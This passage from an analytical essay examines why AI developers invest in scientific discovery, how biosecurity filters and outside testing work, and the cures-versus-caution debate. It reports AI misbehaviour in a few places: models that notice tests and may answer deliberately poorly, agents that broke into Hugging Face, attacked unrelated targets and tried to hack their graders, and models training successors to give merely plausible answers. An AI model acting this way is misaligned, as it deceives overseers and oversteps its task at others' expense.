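Both companies present the trade-off as one they manage responsibly. Anthropic's Kauderer-Abrams told Reuters that "we're always balancing" faster medicines against the risk of misuse. In June, Anthropic blocked nearly all biology despite complaints and lost use, which partly supports his claim. Keeping that balance will be harder if a model crosses CB-2 after drug companies have built their work around it.

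### Who checks the developers

Outside organisations get some access to models before release. Help Net Security reports that the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, tested the model behind Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2, as did Frontier Design and METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems. It does not say whether any of them tested biology. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5*, CAISI, a US government centre for AI testing, examined Fable 5's safeguards and agreed that they were very strong, but that passage concerns hacking. Such tests are useful, but the developer still makes the decision about a biological threshold.

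Outside measurements let readers compare a company's decisions with an outsider's estimate. Mowshowitz, for example, disputes Anthropic's conclusion that Mythos 5.2 had not crossed a threshold for speeding up AI research, citing METR's estimate that AI was already making that work inside Anthropic about 1.9 times as fast. For CB-2, by contrast, the published results come from Anthropic's own exercises.

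Tests may also become less reliable as the models improve. Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 said more often than any other recent Claude model that they suspected they were being tested, and Anthropic acknowledges that this makes their behaviour in real use harder to predict. Models that behave differently when tested would be a particular problem for assessments of dangerous capabilities, where a deliberately poor answer looks the same as a lack of knowledge.

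Britain is building a more permanent check, an AI Biosecurity Lab that will use AI to speed up medical research and study how to stop people from using it to make weapons. The government is providing £100 million, and OpenAI and Anthropic have together committed up to £200 million. If they pay the full amount, two-thirds of the money will come from the companies whose models the lab should be examining most critically. Expertise is also scarce outside the companies. For example, Zhang, whose study found large gains for novices, has worked at OpenAI since June.

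RAND, an American research organisation, argues that no single safeguard can prevent an attempt to develop a weapon with AI. It recommends several layers, including limits on access, screening of orders for dangerous materials, detection of misuse, and deterrence and response. Sella Nevo, who directs RAND's work on AI and security, says "the window for building preventive infrastructure is open now".

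Even perfect filters on Claude and GPT would not restrict other models. Stanford University and the Arc Institute used Evo, a family of models trained on DNA, to design complete bacteriophage genomes, and 16 of the designs produced viruses that killed *E. coli*. These viruses do not infect people, but the work shows that small specialised models can design working genomes without a frontier developer's help. Screening orders for physical materials would catch dangerous ones whichever model the buyer had used. It could also let developers loosen their filters for ordinary scientists, because the filters would no longer be the last obstacle between a malicious user and a weapon.

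## What the cases share and where they differ

Anthropic and OpenAI can charge vetted scientists for biology models immediately, but it will take years to learn whether those scientists found a medicine. The other cases link payment to proof of results differently.

| Case | Who pays | When the money arrives | What the developer keeps | Time needed to check a result | Main hazard |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
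| Anthropic's research software and drug programmes | Subscribers and drug companies; Anthropic funds its own drugs | Fees at once, drug sales perhaps a decade or more away | Fees, and ownership of Mithril's antibodies | Hours for a document, weeks for binding, years for patients | Mistakes in delegated work that nobody catches |
| OpenAI's research models | Vetted organisations | At once, by the token | Fees, in every arrangement made public | Hours or days for an analysis, years for a drug | Loss of control over unpublished research |
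| Alphabet's Isomorphic Labs | Investors and four drug companies | Some at signing, most over a decade or more | Private models, its own drug candidates, royalties | Weeks for binding, years for patients | Claims that outsiders cannot test |
| Start-ups devoted to science | Investors and a few industrial customers | Service fees at once, the rest after a discovery | Software and the data from its own experiments | Days for a material, longer in biology | Misread experiments that train the next model |
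| Genesis Mission | Taxpayers, with credits from companies | On Congress's schedule, mostly to laboratories | Scientists' feedback and a chance of later sales | Varies by project | Public laboratories that depend on one supplier |
| Mathematics | Developers themselves | No direct income | Training methods, but not the theorems | Minutes to a day for a formal proof | Proofs that nobody understands |
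| Research on AI itself | The developer | Within months, as saved computing | Everything, while it stays secret | Seconds to hours for a faster program | Flaws passed to later models, and progress that outruns testing |
| Vetted access to biology models | Approved organisations | At once | Fees | Nobody can observe an attack that a filter prevented | Help with a weapon |

Few scientific fields have both results that can be checked quickly and customers who will pay for them. A computer can check a formal proof within a day, but almost nobody buys proofs. Drug companies have plenty of money but wait years to learn whether a medicine works. Research on AI itself has both advantages, but only for work that a computer can score. The developer is its own customer and can measure a program's speed in seconds.

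### Five explanations of the investment

A company can have several motives at once, so what counts is whether an explanation predicts something that the others do not.

If developers invest in discovery to find new revenue, one would expect them to spend most where customers pay most, and to avoid theorems and rare diseases. OpenAI's life science business fits this well, with its premium-priced biology model and its purchase of Orchestra Bio. Alphabet fits even better, since it tightened the terms on each model as the predictions became more useful to drug companies. Mathematics does not fit, and at first sight neither do Mithril's muscular dystrophy programmes.

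Companies also spent heavily on science before they had disclosed any earnings from it, but this is weak evidence of their motives, because a small chance of a large new market would justify the spending. Anthropic paid about $400 million for Coefficient Bio when, according to a Morningstar analyst, it had not worked out how to make life sciences lucrative. That was little more than two days of Anthropic's revenue in the third quarter of 2026. The terms of the companies' deals are better evidence. A company that wanted the largest possible income from medicine would try to own drug candidates, as Alphabet does, whereas Anthropic and OpenAI have mostly charged fees.

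If a company's mission is sincere, we would expect it to do work at its own expense that helps people who cannot pay. Alphabet gave AlphaFold 2 away, and Anthropic chose to work on diseases that drug companies consider unprofitable. Anthropic's case also includes strong personal evidence of sincerity. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) recalls that he began as a biologist looking for treatments for diseases that had affected his family, and moved to AI in 2014 because he thought it would speed up that work.

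These gifts were mostly cheap, however, and Alphabet stopped making them when the models became more valuable. Drugs for rare diseases can also be profitable, so a programme for malaria, whose patients are mostly poor, would be a clearer sign of charity. Anthropic's launch of Fable 5 is evidence against a charitable motive, because programmers got access immediately and biologists had to wait. Amodei writes that Anthropic has at many points given up revenue or part of its lead for the sake of its mission. Mowshowitz, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, agrees that it sometimes does this but says that at other times it does not. The mission probably explains why Amodei entered the field better than it explains how Anthropic divides its computing power, which goes mainly to developing general models.

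Critics prefer a third explanation, that discovery appeals to investors and the public. If they are right, developers should make vivid claims timed to help with fundraising, and talk about discovery more than they spend on it. This explanation fits start-ups best, because investors have supplied nearly all their money so far. Isomorphic has raised far more from investors than its first two partners paid at signing. Anthropic's prospectus mentioned curing cancer, although the company's most advanced programme had only reached testing in mice.

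The New Republic's *The AI Giants’ Doomsaying Is Also a Sales Pitch* applies the same explanation to warnings. It points out that Anthropic raised $30 billion 17 days after Amodei published a long essay on the dangers of AI in January 2026, and it calls the essay "a pitch deck too". Anthropic and OpenAI raise money and publish essays so often that the short gap proves little, as with the mathematics announcements. The explanation is also weak because no statement could count against it if promises of cures and warnings of catastrophe both count as salesmanship.

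Work that a company kept quiet is better evidence of its motives. Google had used AlphaEvolve's job-scheduling rule in its data centres for more than a year before it announced the system, so publicity cannot have been the reason for that work. OpenAI's willingness to publish a Navier–Stokes proof and decline the $1 million prize fits the publicity explanation much better.

Developers might also invest in science because hard, checkable problems make a model better at everything. This explanation predicts that they will invest heavily in mathematics whether or not it has buyers, take little interest in owning drugs, and see their models score better in other fields. Their investment in mathematics fits the first prediction. Anthropic says that running drug programmes shows its staff where Claude fails, which is a version of the same idea.

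The academic experiments on smaller models gave only weak evidence that skills carry over. *AI for Scientific Discovery is a Social Problem* (Channing and Ghosh, 2025) reproduces an example from physics, in which a model trained on planetary orbits predicted the planets' paths accurately. The forces implied by its predictions did not match Newton's law of gravity, so it had not learned the rule that produces the paths. The example shows why a good score in a field does not guarantee that a model has learned something it can use elsewhere, though it does not settle the question for much larger models. Isomorphic's private models count more directly against skill transfer as a reason to invest, since they are specialised and have no announced role in training Gemini.

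The last explanation is that discovery speeds up AI development. If so, we would expect companies to use their best systems on their own code first, keep the methods secret and give this work most of their computing. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic do all three. A 1% saving on training can be worth as much as the royalty on a successful medicine. Amodei (2026) says in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that AI has advanced drastically faster since about the summer, mainly because AI increasingly helps to build the next generation.

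But faster AI development cannot explain antibodies for muscular dystrophy, a $5 billion round for drug design or a search for superconductors. Some materials research helps cool chips, but that connection is weak. AI development is the strongest of the five explanations for Anthropic and OpenAI, judging by how much they spend on computing. New revenue fits most of the facts about their biology work, though their choice of neglected diseases probably also reflects their mission. The desire to impress investors affects what companies announce more than what they build.

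### Which fields and abilities get attention

Whatever their motive, developers work most readily where data is plentiful, results can be checked quickly and someone wealthy wants those results. AlphaFold had a large public archive to learn from, Periodic chose a field with fairly quick experiments, and CuspAI turned from clean water to semiconductors when chip suppliers asked.

Most scientific fields have far less data than protein structure research. According to Channing and Ghosh, a typical cancer genomics study measures 10,000 genes in 100 patients. With so many more genes than patients, some combination of genes will match the patients' outcomes by chance, as may have happened with the prostate cancer genes that Kosmos proposed. More computing does not solve this, because researchers have to recruit more patients.

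Even existing data need tedious work before a model can use them. Channing and Ghosh cite a project that spent 329.5 hours over six months matching nine files from a cancer imaging archive, and found only 41 data fields that three or more of the files shared. They argue that universities rarely reward this work in hiring and promotion. Companies also have little reason to pay for it if a competitor can use the result. The Genesis Mission, which has cleaned up hundreds of datasets, may help neglected fields more through this work than by handing out free tokens.

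Commercial goals also favour agents that can work for a long time with tools and without supervision. Developers that charge by the token earn more from long runs, and customers save more when nobody has to supervise the work. Anthropic's enzyme search, its protein-design sessions and Edison's Kosmos all depend on agents that keep working for many hours. Programmers want the same ability, so science adds to existing demand.

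This is also the ability that worries safety researchers most. In July 2026 OpenAI's agents worked together, used tools and kept going until they had broken into Hugging Face. Amodei says they attacked targets unrelated to their task and tried to hack the software that graded them. A laboratory that asks an agent to find a binder overnight wants most of the same persistence. Developers have to teach the agent which obstacles it may work around and which it must respect, and a customer who sees only the finished binder will not know whether the agent learned this.

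### How AI has changed what scientists study

The best large-scale evidence on narrowing is about scientists rather than AI companies. *Artificial Intelligence Tools Expand Scientists' Impact but Contract Science's Focus* (Hao, Xu and colleagues, 2024), later accepted by *Nature*, analyzes 41.3 million papers published between 1980 and 2025 in biology, medicine, chemistry, physics, materials science and geology.

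To find the papers that used AI, the researchers first trained a language model to recognise them by title and abstract, using papers from AI journals and conferences as examples. When they compared its choices with those of 12 experts on a sample, it scored 0.875 out of 1 on a measure that penalises both missed papers and false alarms. The model identified 310,957 papers as using AI, or 0.75% of the total.

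Scientists who used AI published 3.02 times as many papers a year as those who did not and received 4.84 times as many citations. Junior researchers who used AI became project leaders 1.37 years sooner. Teams that used AI were also smaller, with an average of 1.99 junior members instead of 2.89.

To measure how widely the papers ranged, Hao and colleagues represented each one as a point in a 768-dimensional space, where papers on similar subjects lie close together. They then drew batches of papers and measured how wide an area each batch covered. The median width was 4.63% smaller for AI papers than for other papers. AI papers covered a narrower area in all six disciplines and in more than 70% of their subfields.

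The researchers then looked at papers that cite the same earlier work. When that work used AI, the papers citing it were 22% less likely to cite one another, and some pairs were near duplicates whose authors seem not to have known of each other. The follow-up work to a single AI paper covered a slightly wider range of subjects than the follow-up to other papers, so the narrowing comes from many AI papers gathering around the same subjects rather than from each one limiting the work that follows it.

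Hao and colleagues tested possible reasons why AI papers concentrate on certain topics. A topic's popularity, the impact of its earlier work and funders' priorities explained almost nothing, but the amount of available data appeared to matter a lot. They compare this to searching under a lamp post because the light is good there.

A gap of 4.63% is modest, and the abstract's claim that AI adoption "shrinks" the range of topics is stronger than the comparison allows. AI papers are less than 1% of the total, so their narrower range has hardly changed science as a whole so far. The researchers acknowledge that they cannot fully establish cause and effect. Better-funded scientists may both use AI more and publish more, although AI users' advantage remained when the team compared people with similar early careers. Most of the AI in the study was older machine learning, such as programs that sort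 images, and the evidence on language models is preliminary.

*Does Artificial Intelligence Advance Science?* (2026) found more positive results. Papers that used AI scored higher on two measures of novelty and received more citations in both the short and long term. The gains depended on how scientists used AI, and work that adapted it closely to a field's problems did especially well. The two studies can both be right, because a hundred papers on protein shapes may each be original while none of them addresses a neighbouring subject.

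Neither study measures what AI developers choose to build, but developers face the same shortage of data outside a few fields. They also have a stronger reason than universities to avoid the fields that lack data, because a start-up with investors to satisfy usually cannot hire someone to study an obscure fungus the way a university can.

### What general models do for fields without buyers

Developers can answer that they do not need to choose fields. Once programmers and drug companies have paid for a general model, serving a palaeontologist costs only the computing for each answer, a small fraction of the price. Anyone with a paid plan can use Claude Science, whatever they study. Google lets academics use AlphaGenome, which predicts how changes in DNA affect gene activity, for free. The human genome allows about nine billion single-letter changes, far too many to test one at a time in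 a laboratory.

This argument works well for the parts of research that every field shares. A palaeontologist reads papers, writes code, makes figures and applies for grants, and a model trained for richer customers can help with all of these tasks. Lecoq's review articles and Francis's genetic analyses are examples of this benefit. The argument also weakens the claim that commercial goals harm neglected fields, because those fields are better off with a model built for someone else than with none.

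General models cannot supply the new measurements that a field needs. If only a dozen fossils of a species exist, a better model can describe them faster but cannot provide more. Specialised models such as AlphaFold made the largest advances in their own subjects, and each needed a large, clean dataset that somebody had already paid to collect. General models will therefore probably raise productivity in most fields, while the biggest gains remain in the few that have such data. Some biologists get less help than palaeontologists because safety filters send their questions to a weaker model.

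### Which risks have a paying advocate

The same buyers also influence which risks developers work on. Drug companies need records they can trace, so Claude Science links every figure to its code. Customers worry about their secrets, so developers write contracts that limit training on private data, and Anthropic is moving its safety monitoring into storage that customers control. The export controls on Mythos 5 gave Anthropic a similar reason to satisfy officials, who could withhold permission just as customers could withhold money.

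Other risks, such as that of a biological weapon, fall mostly on people who aren't Anthropic's customers. But if Anthropic's filter blocks a toxicologist's harmless question, she can take her budget to OpenAI. Commercial pressure therefore favours looser filters, and nearly all the pressure for stricter ones comes from governments. During 2026 Anthropic blocked fewer and fewer biology requests without saying what evidence would put a model over its next danger threshold.

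Some harms also appear too late for buyers to notice. If a model trains its successor to produce answers that merely look right, customers may praise both models for months. A false claim in a Kosmos report may end up in a published paper and cost the next laboratory far more than the original run did. Mathematicians want proofs they can learn from, but they can influence OpenAI mainly by embarrassing it. Nobody pays for slower AI progress either, except perhaps rivals.

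Insurers could draw attention to some of these risks, because they lose money when unlikely things go wrong, but they play almost no part in the eight cases. A company that tests medicines in people normally needs insurance against injuries, and its insurer might reasonably ask who checked the emails that Claude drafted. If insurers instead exclude AI mistakes from their policies, the customer bears the loss and has more reason to demand evidence from the developer. That would help with errors in ordinary work but not with a pandemic, which no insurer could afford to cover in full.

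Amodei argues in his November essay that the market does more for safety than people assume. Anthropic has recruited thousands of people, and he says many came because of a particular responsible practice. He asks them to tell the companies they turned down why, and he reports that those companies then become much more interested in the practice. He adds that customers and the media sometimes have a similar effect. His account is plausible because skilled researchers are scarce, which gives companies a reason to heed their opinions. Mowshowitz worries that applicants who want to fit in at Anthropic may praise whatever they think the company wants to hear. Recruits can also reward only the practices they have heard of, so this pressure works better for public commitments than for hidden flaws in training.

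Rules have to do an advocate's work where the market does not supply one. *Scientific slop*, an article on generative AI in genomics, argues that societies have restrained a technology only where a substitute exists, where the incentive to defy the restraint is weak, or where regulators can control a single point that everyone must pass through. It concludes that AI meets none of these conditions. That is convincing for the use of AI tools in ordinary laboratories, which nobody could police. It is less convincing for two of the hazards here, because suppliers of DNA can screen their orders and, for now, only a few companies can afford the chips to train a frontier model.

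### How promised cures enter the argument about speed

Those companies' ambitions are large enough to make medicine important to the debate about how fast they should go, because if AI will cure cancer, anyone who delays it is letting people die. The venture capitalist Marc Andreessen put this bluntly in his 2023 manifesto, writing that "any deceleration of AI will cost lives", as quoted in Prospect's *The sirens of the AI apocalypse*. Planned Obsolescence's *The costs of caution* argued more carefully that someone who expects people to cure cancer eventually, perhaps by 2200, should expect AI that can do the work of human researchers to do it much sooner, so caution would also lead to deaths.

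Amodei gave this hope its best-known numbers in *Machines of Loving Grace*, an essay from October 2024. He predicted that, once powerful AI existed, biologists could make 50 to 100 years' worth of progress in five to ten years. He also listed limits on how much intelligence could speed up progress, including slow experiments, missing data and rules made by people, though he expected AI to find ways round many of them. He was aware that AI companies can sound like propagandists when they dwell on the benefits. In *The Adolescence of Technology*, Amodei (2026) wrote that he had wanted the earlier essay to give people "something inspiring to fight for".

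By September 2026, Amodei was expressing the same hope in an essay that proposed companies improve their models more slowly. He wrote that AI could cure most major diseases in the next five to ten years, and that his father had died of a disease that became curable only a few years later. He still favored slowing down because he thought an extra year or two could greatly reduce the chance of something going seriously wrong.

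His medical forecast is hard to reconcile with the drug industry's record. At average speed, a medicine that began human trials in December 2026 would reach patients in mid-2037. Curing most major diseases by 2036 would require far faster trials than today's, or cures that are already in trials. The computer scientist Emma Pierson, who studies AI and carries a mutation that raises her risk of cancer, made a related argument in the *Atlantic*. According to AI Brief's *AI professor argues cancer promise does not justify rushing frontier AI* (2026), she expects AI to help with cancer, but thinks that clinical trials, finite biological data and ethical limits on experiments will slow it in ways that do not apply to chess or coding.

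Opponents of a slowdown used medicine for the opposite purpose. Townhall's *If Whoever Wins AI Wins, Why Are We Preventing It From Reaching* (2026), an opinion column, warned that holding back medical AI could mean missed diagnoses and delayed treatment. Its examples include a program that recognises heart attacks from electrical recordings and software that finds free appointments for scans. It correctly notes that people wrongly lump such tools together with the models that raise fears of cyberattacks and engineered germs. But that distinction defeats most of its complaint about Amodei, who proposed to pace the most capable general models, which would let hospitals keep tools like the heart attack detector, and wrote that pacing did not mean halting technical progress. The column's better example is OpenAI's study of antibiotic discovery, which used a frontier general model.

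### The strength of the case for speed

Suppose, to make the argument for speed as strong as possible, that delaying frontier AI by a year would delay a complete cure for cancer by a year. Cancer kills almost 10 million people a year, as Tristan Harris says in Center for Humane Technology's *Why Superintelligence Won't Cure Cancer*. Harris, whose mother died of cancer, calls these deaths the "invisible graveyard" of the accelerationists' argument. Talk of hypothetical catastrophes can seem callous when so many people are dying.

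Whether a delay would save lives overall depends on how much risk it removes. A one-year delay would lead to up to 10 million more cancer deaths, or about one for every 800 of the 8.2 billion people alive. It would prevent more deaths than it caused if it lowered the chance of a catastrophe that kills everyone by more than about 0.12 percentage points. That threshold would be lower if the calculation counted years of life, because most people who die of cancer are older, and lower still if it included people not yet born. On the same assumptions, a ten-year delay would lead to up to 100 million deaths and would have to lower the risk by about 1.2 points.

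*The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023) uses a similar method for science in general. In its example, a parent's child will be born just as knowledge becomes advanced enough to make engineered plagues possible. From then on, everyone has an extra yearly chance d of dying in such a disaster. The parent can delay science by a year, which spares the child and the grandchild one year of that danger each. If a full life is worth U, avoiding that danger is worth 2dU, and the parent should slow science only if this exceeds what the year of science would have given them.

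If d is 0.1%, the danger avoided is 0.2% of a life shared between two people, or about 29 days each if they live 80 years. A year of science would therefore be worth the risk if it gave each of them more than an extra month of good life. Medicine and rising incomes could plausibly do that, so caution is not automatically the better choice. The calculation changes if the disaster could end humanity, because the loss would then extend far beyond two generations.

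Both calculations depend on how much danger a given delay removes, which nobody can measure. If only one company slows down, the reduction may be close to zero, and patients would wait for almost no benefit. This is the best reply supporters of speed can give, stronger than the promise of cures, but it supports coordination among companies as much as it supports speed.

The case for speed also assumes that cures need the most powerful general AI. One reader of the Planned Obsolescence essay replied that people could cure cancer without human-level general AI, and that there is a middle course between racing to build it and stopping AI altogether. Isomorphic's specialised models and the existing versions of Claude would still work during a slowdown. In the cases here, the usual obstacles to a medicine have been choosing the target and running the trials. A stronger general model might help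 a great deal with choosing targets, but nobody has yet shown that benefit in patients, so the claim that each month of frontier progress saves lives remains a forecast.

In his November essay, Amodei gave three reasons against stopping or pausing AI: authoritarian states must not build it first, it has great benefits, and he believes it can be built safely. The cures are part of the second reason, and his position would hold without them. They were not Donald Trump's reason for rejecting the slowdown either. According to Alberto's *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, the president simply said "whoever wins AI wins".

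Mowshowitz complains that Amodei opens his essays with AI's great potential and asserts without argument that things can turn out well. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, disagrees with Amodei about the length of the delay. He believes that making the risks very small would take many years of slowdown and probably an agreement with China, and he would pause AI research and development as soon as possible while negotiating one. By the rough arithmetic above, that plan could lose many more patients than Amodei's, so it is justified only if the danger is correspondingly large.

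Amodei's first concrete step is a pause far too short for patients to notice. For 14 days after training each model that advances the frontier, Anthropic will not use it for research that improves later models. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, calls the offer so inadequate that it nearly leaves him speechless. He supposes six more generations of Claude, over which the pauses would add up to 84 days. The rule does not stop biologists from using the model during the pause, so concern for patients cannot explain why Anthropic chose two weeks instead of a year. Competition with OpenAI is a much better explanation.
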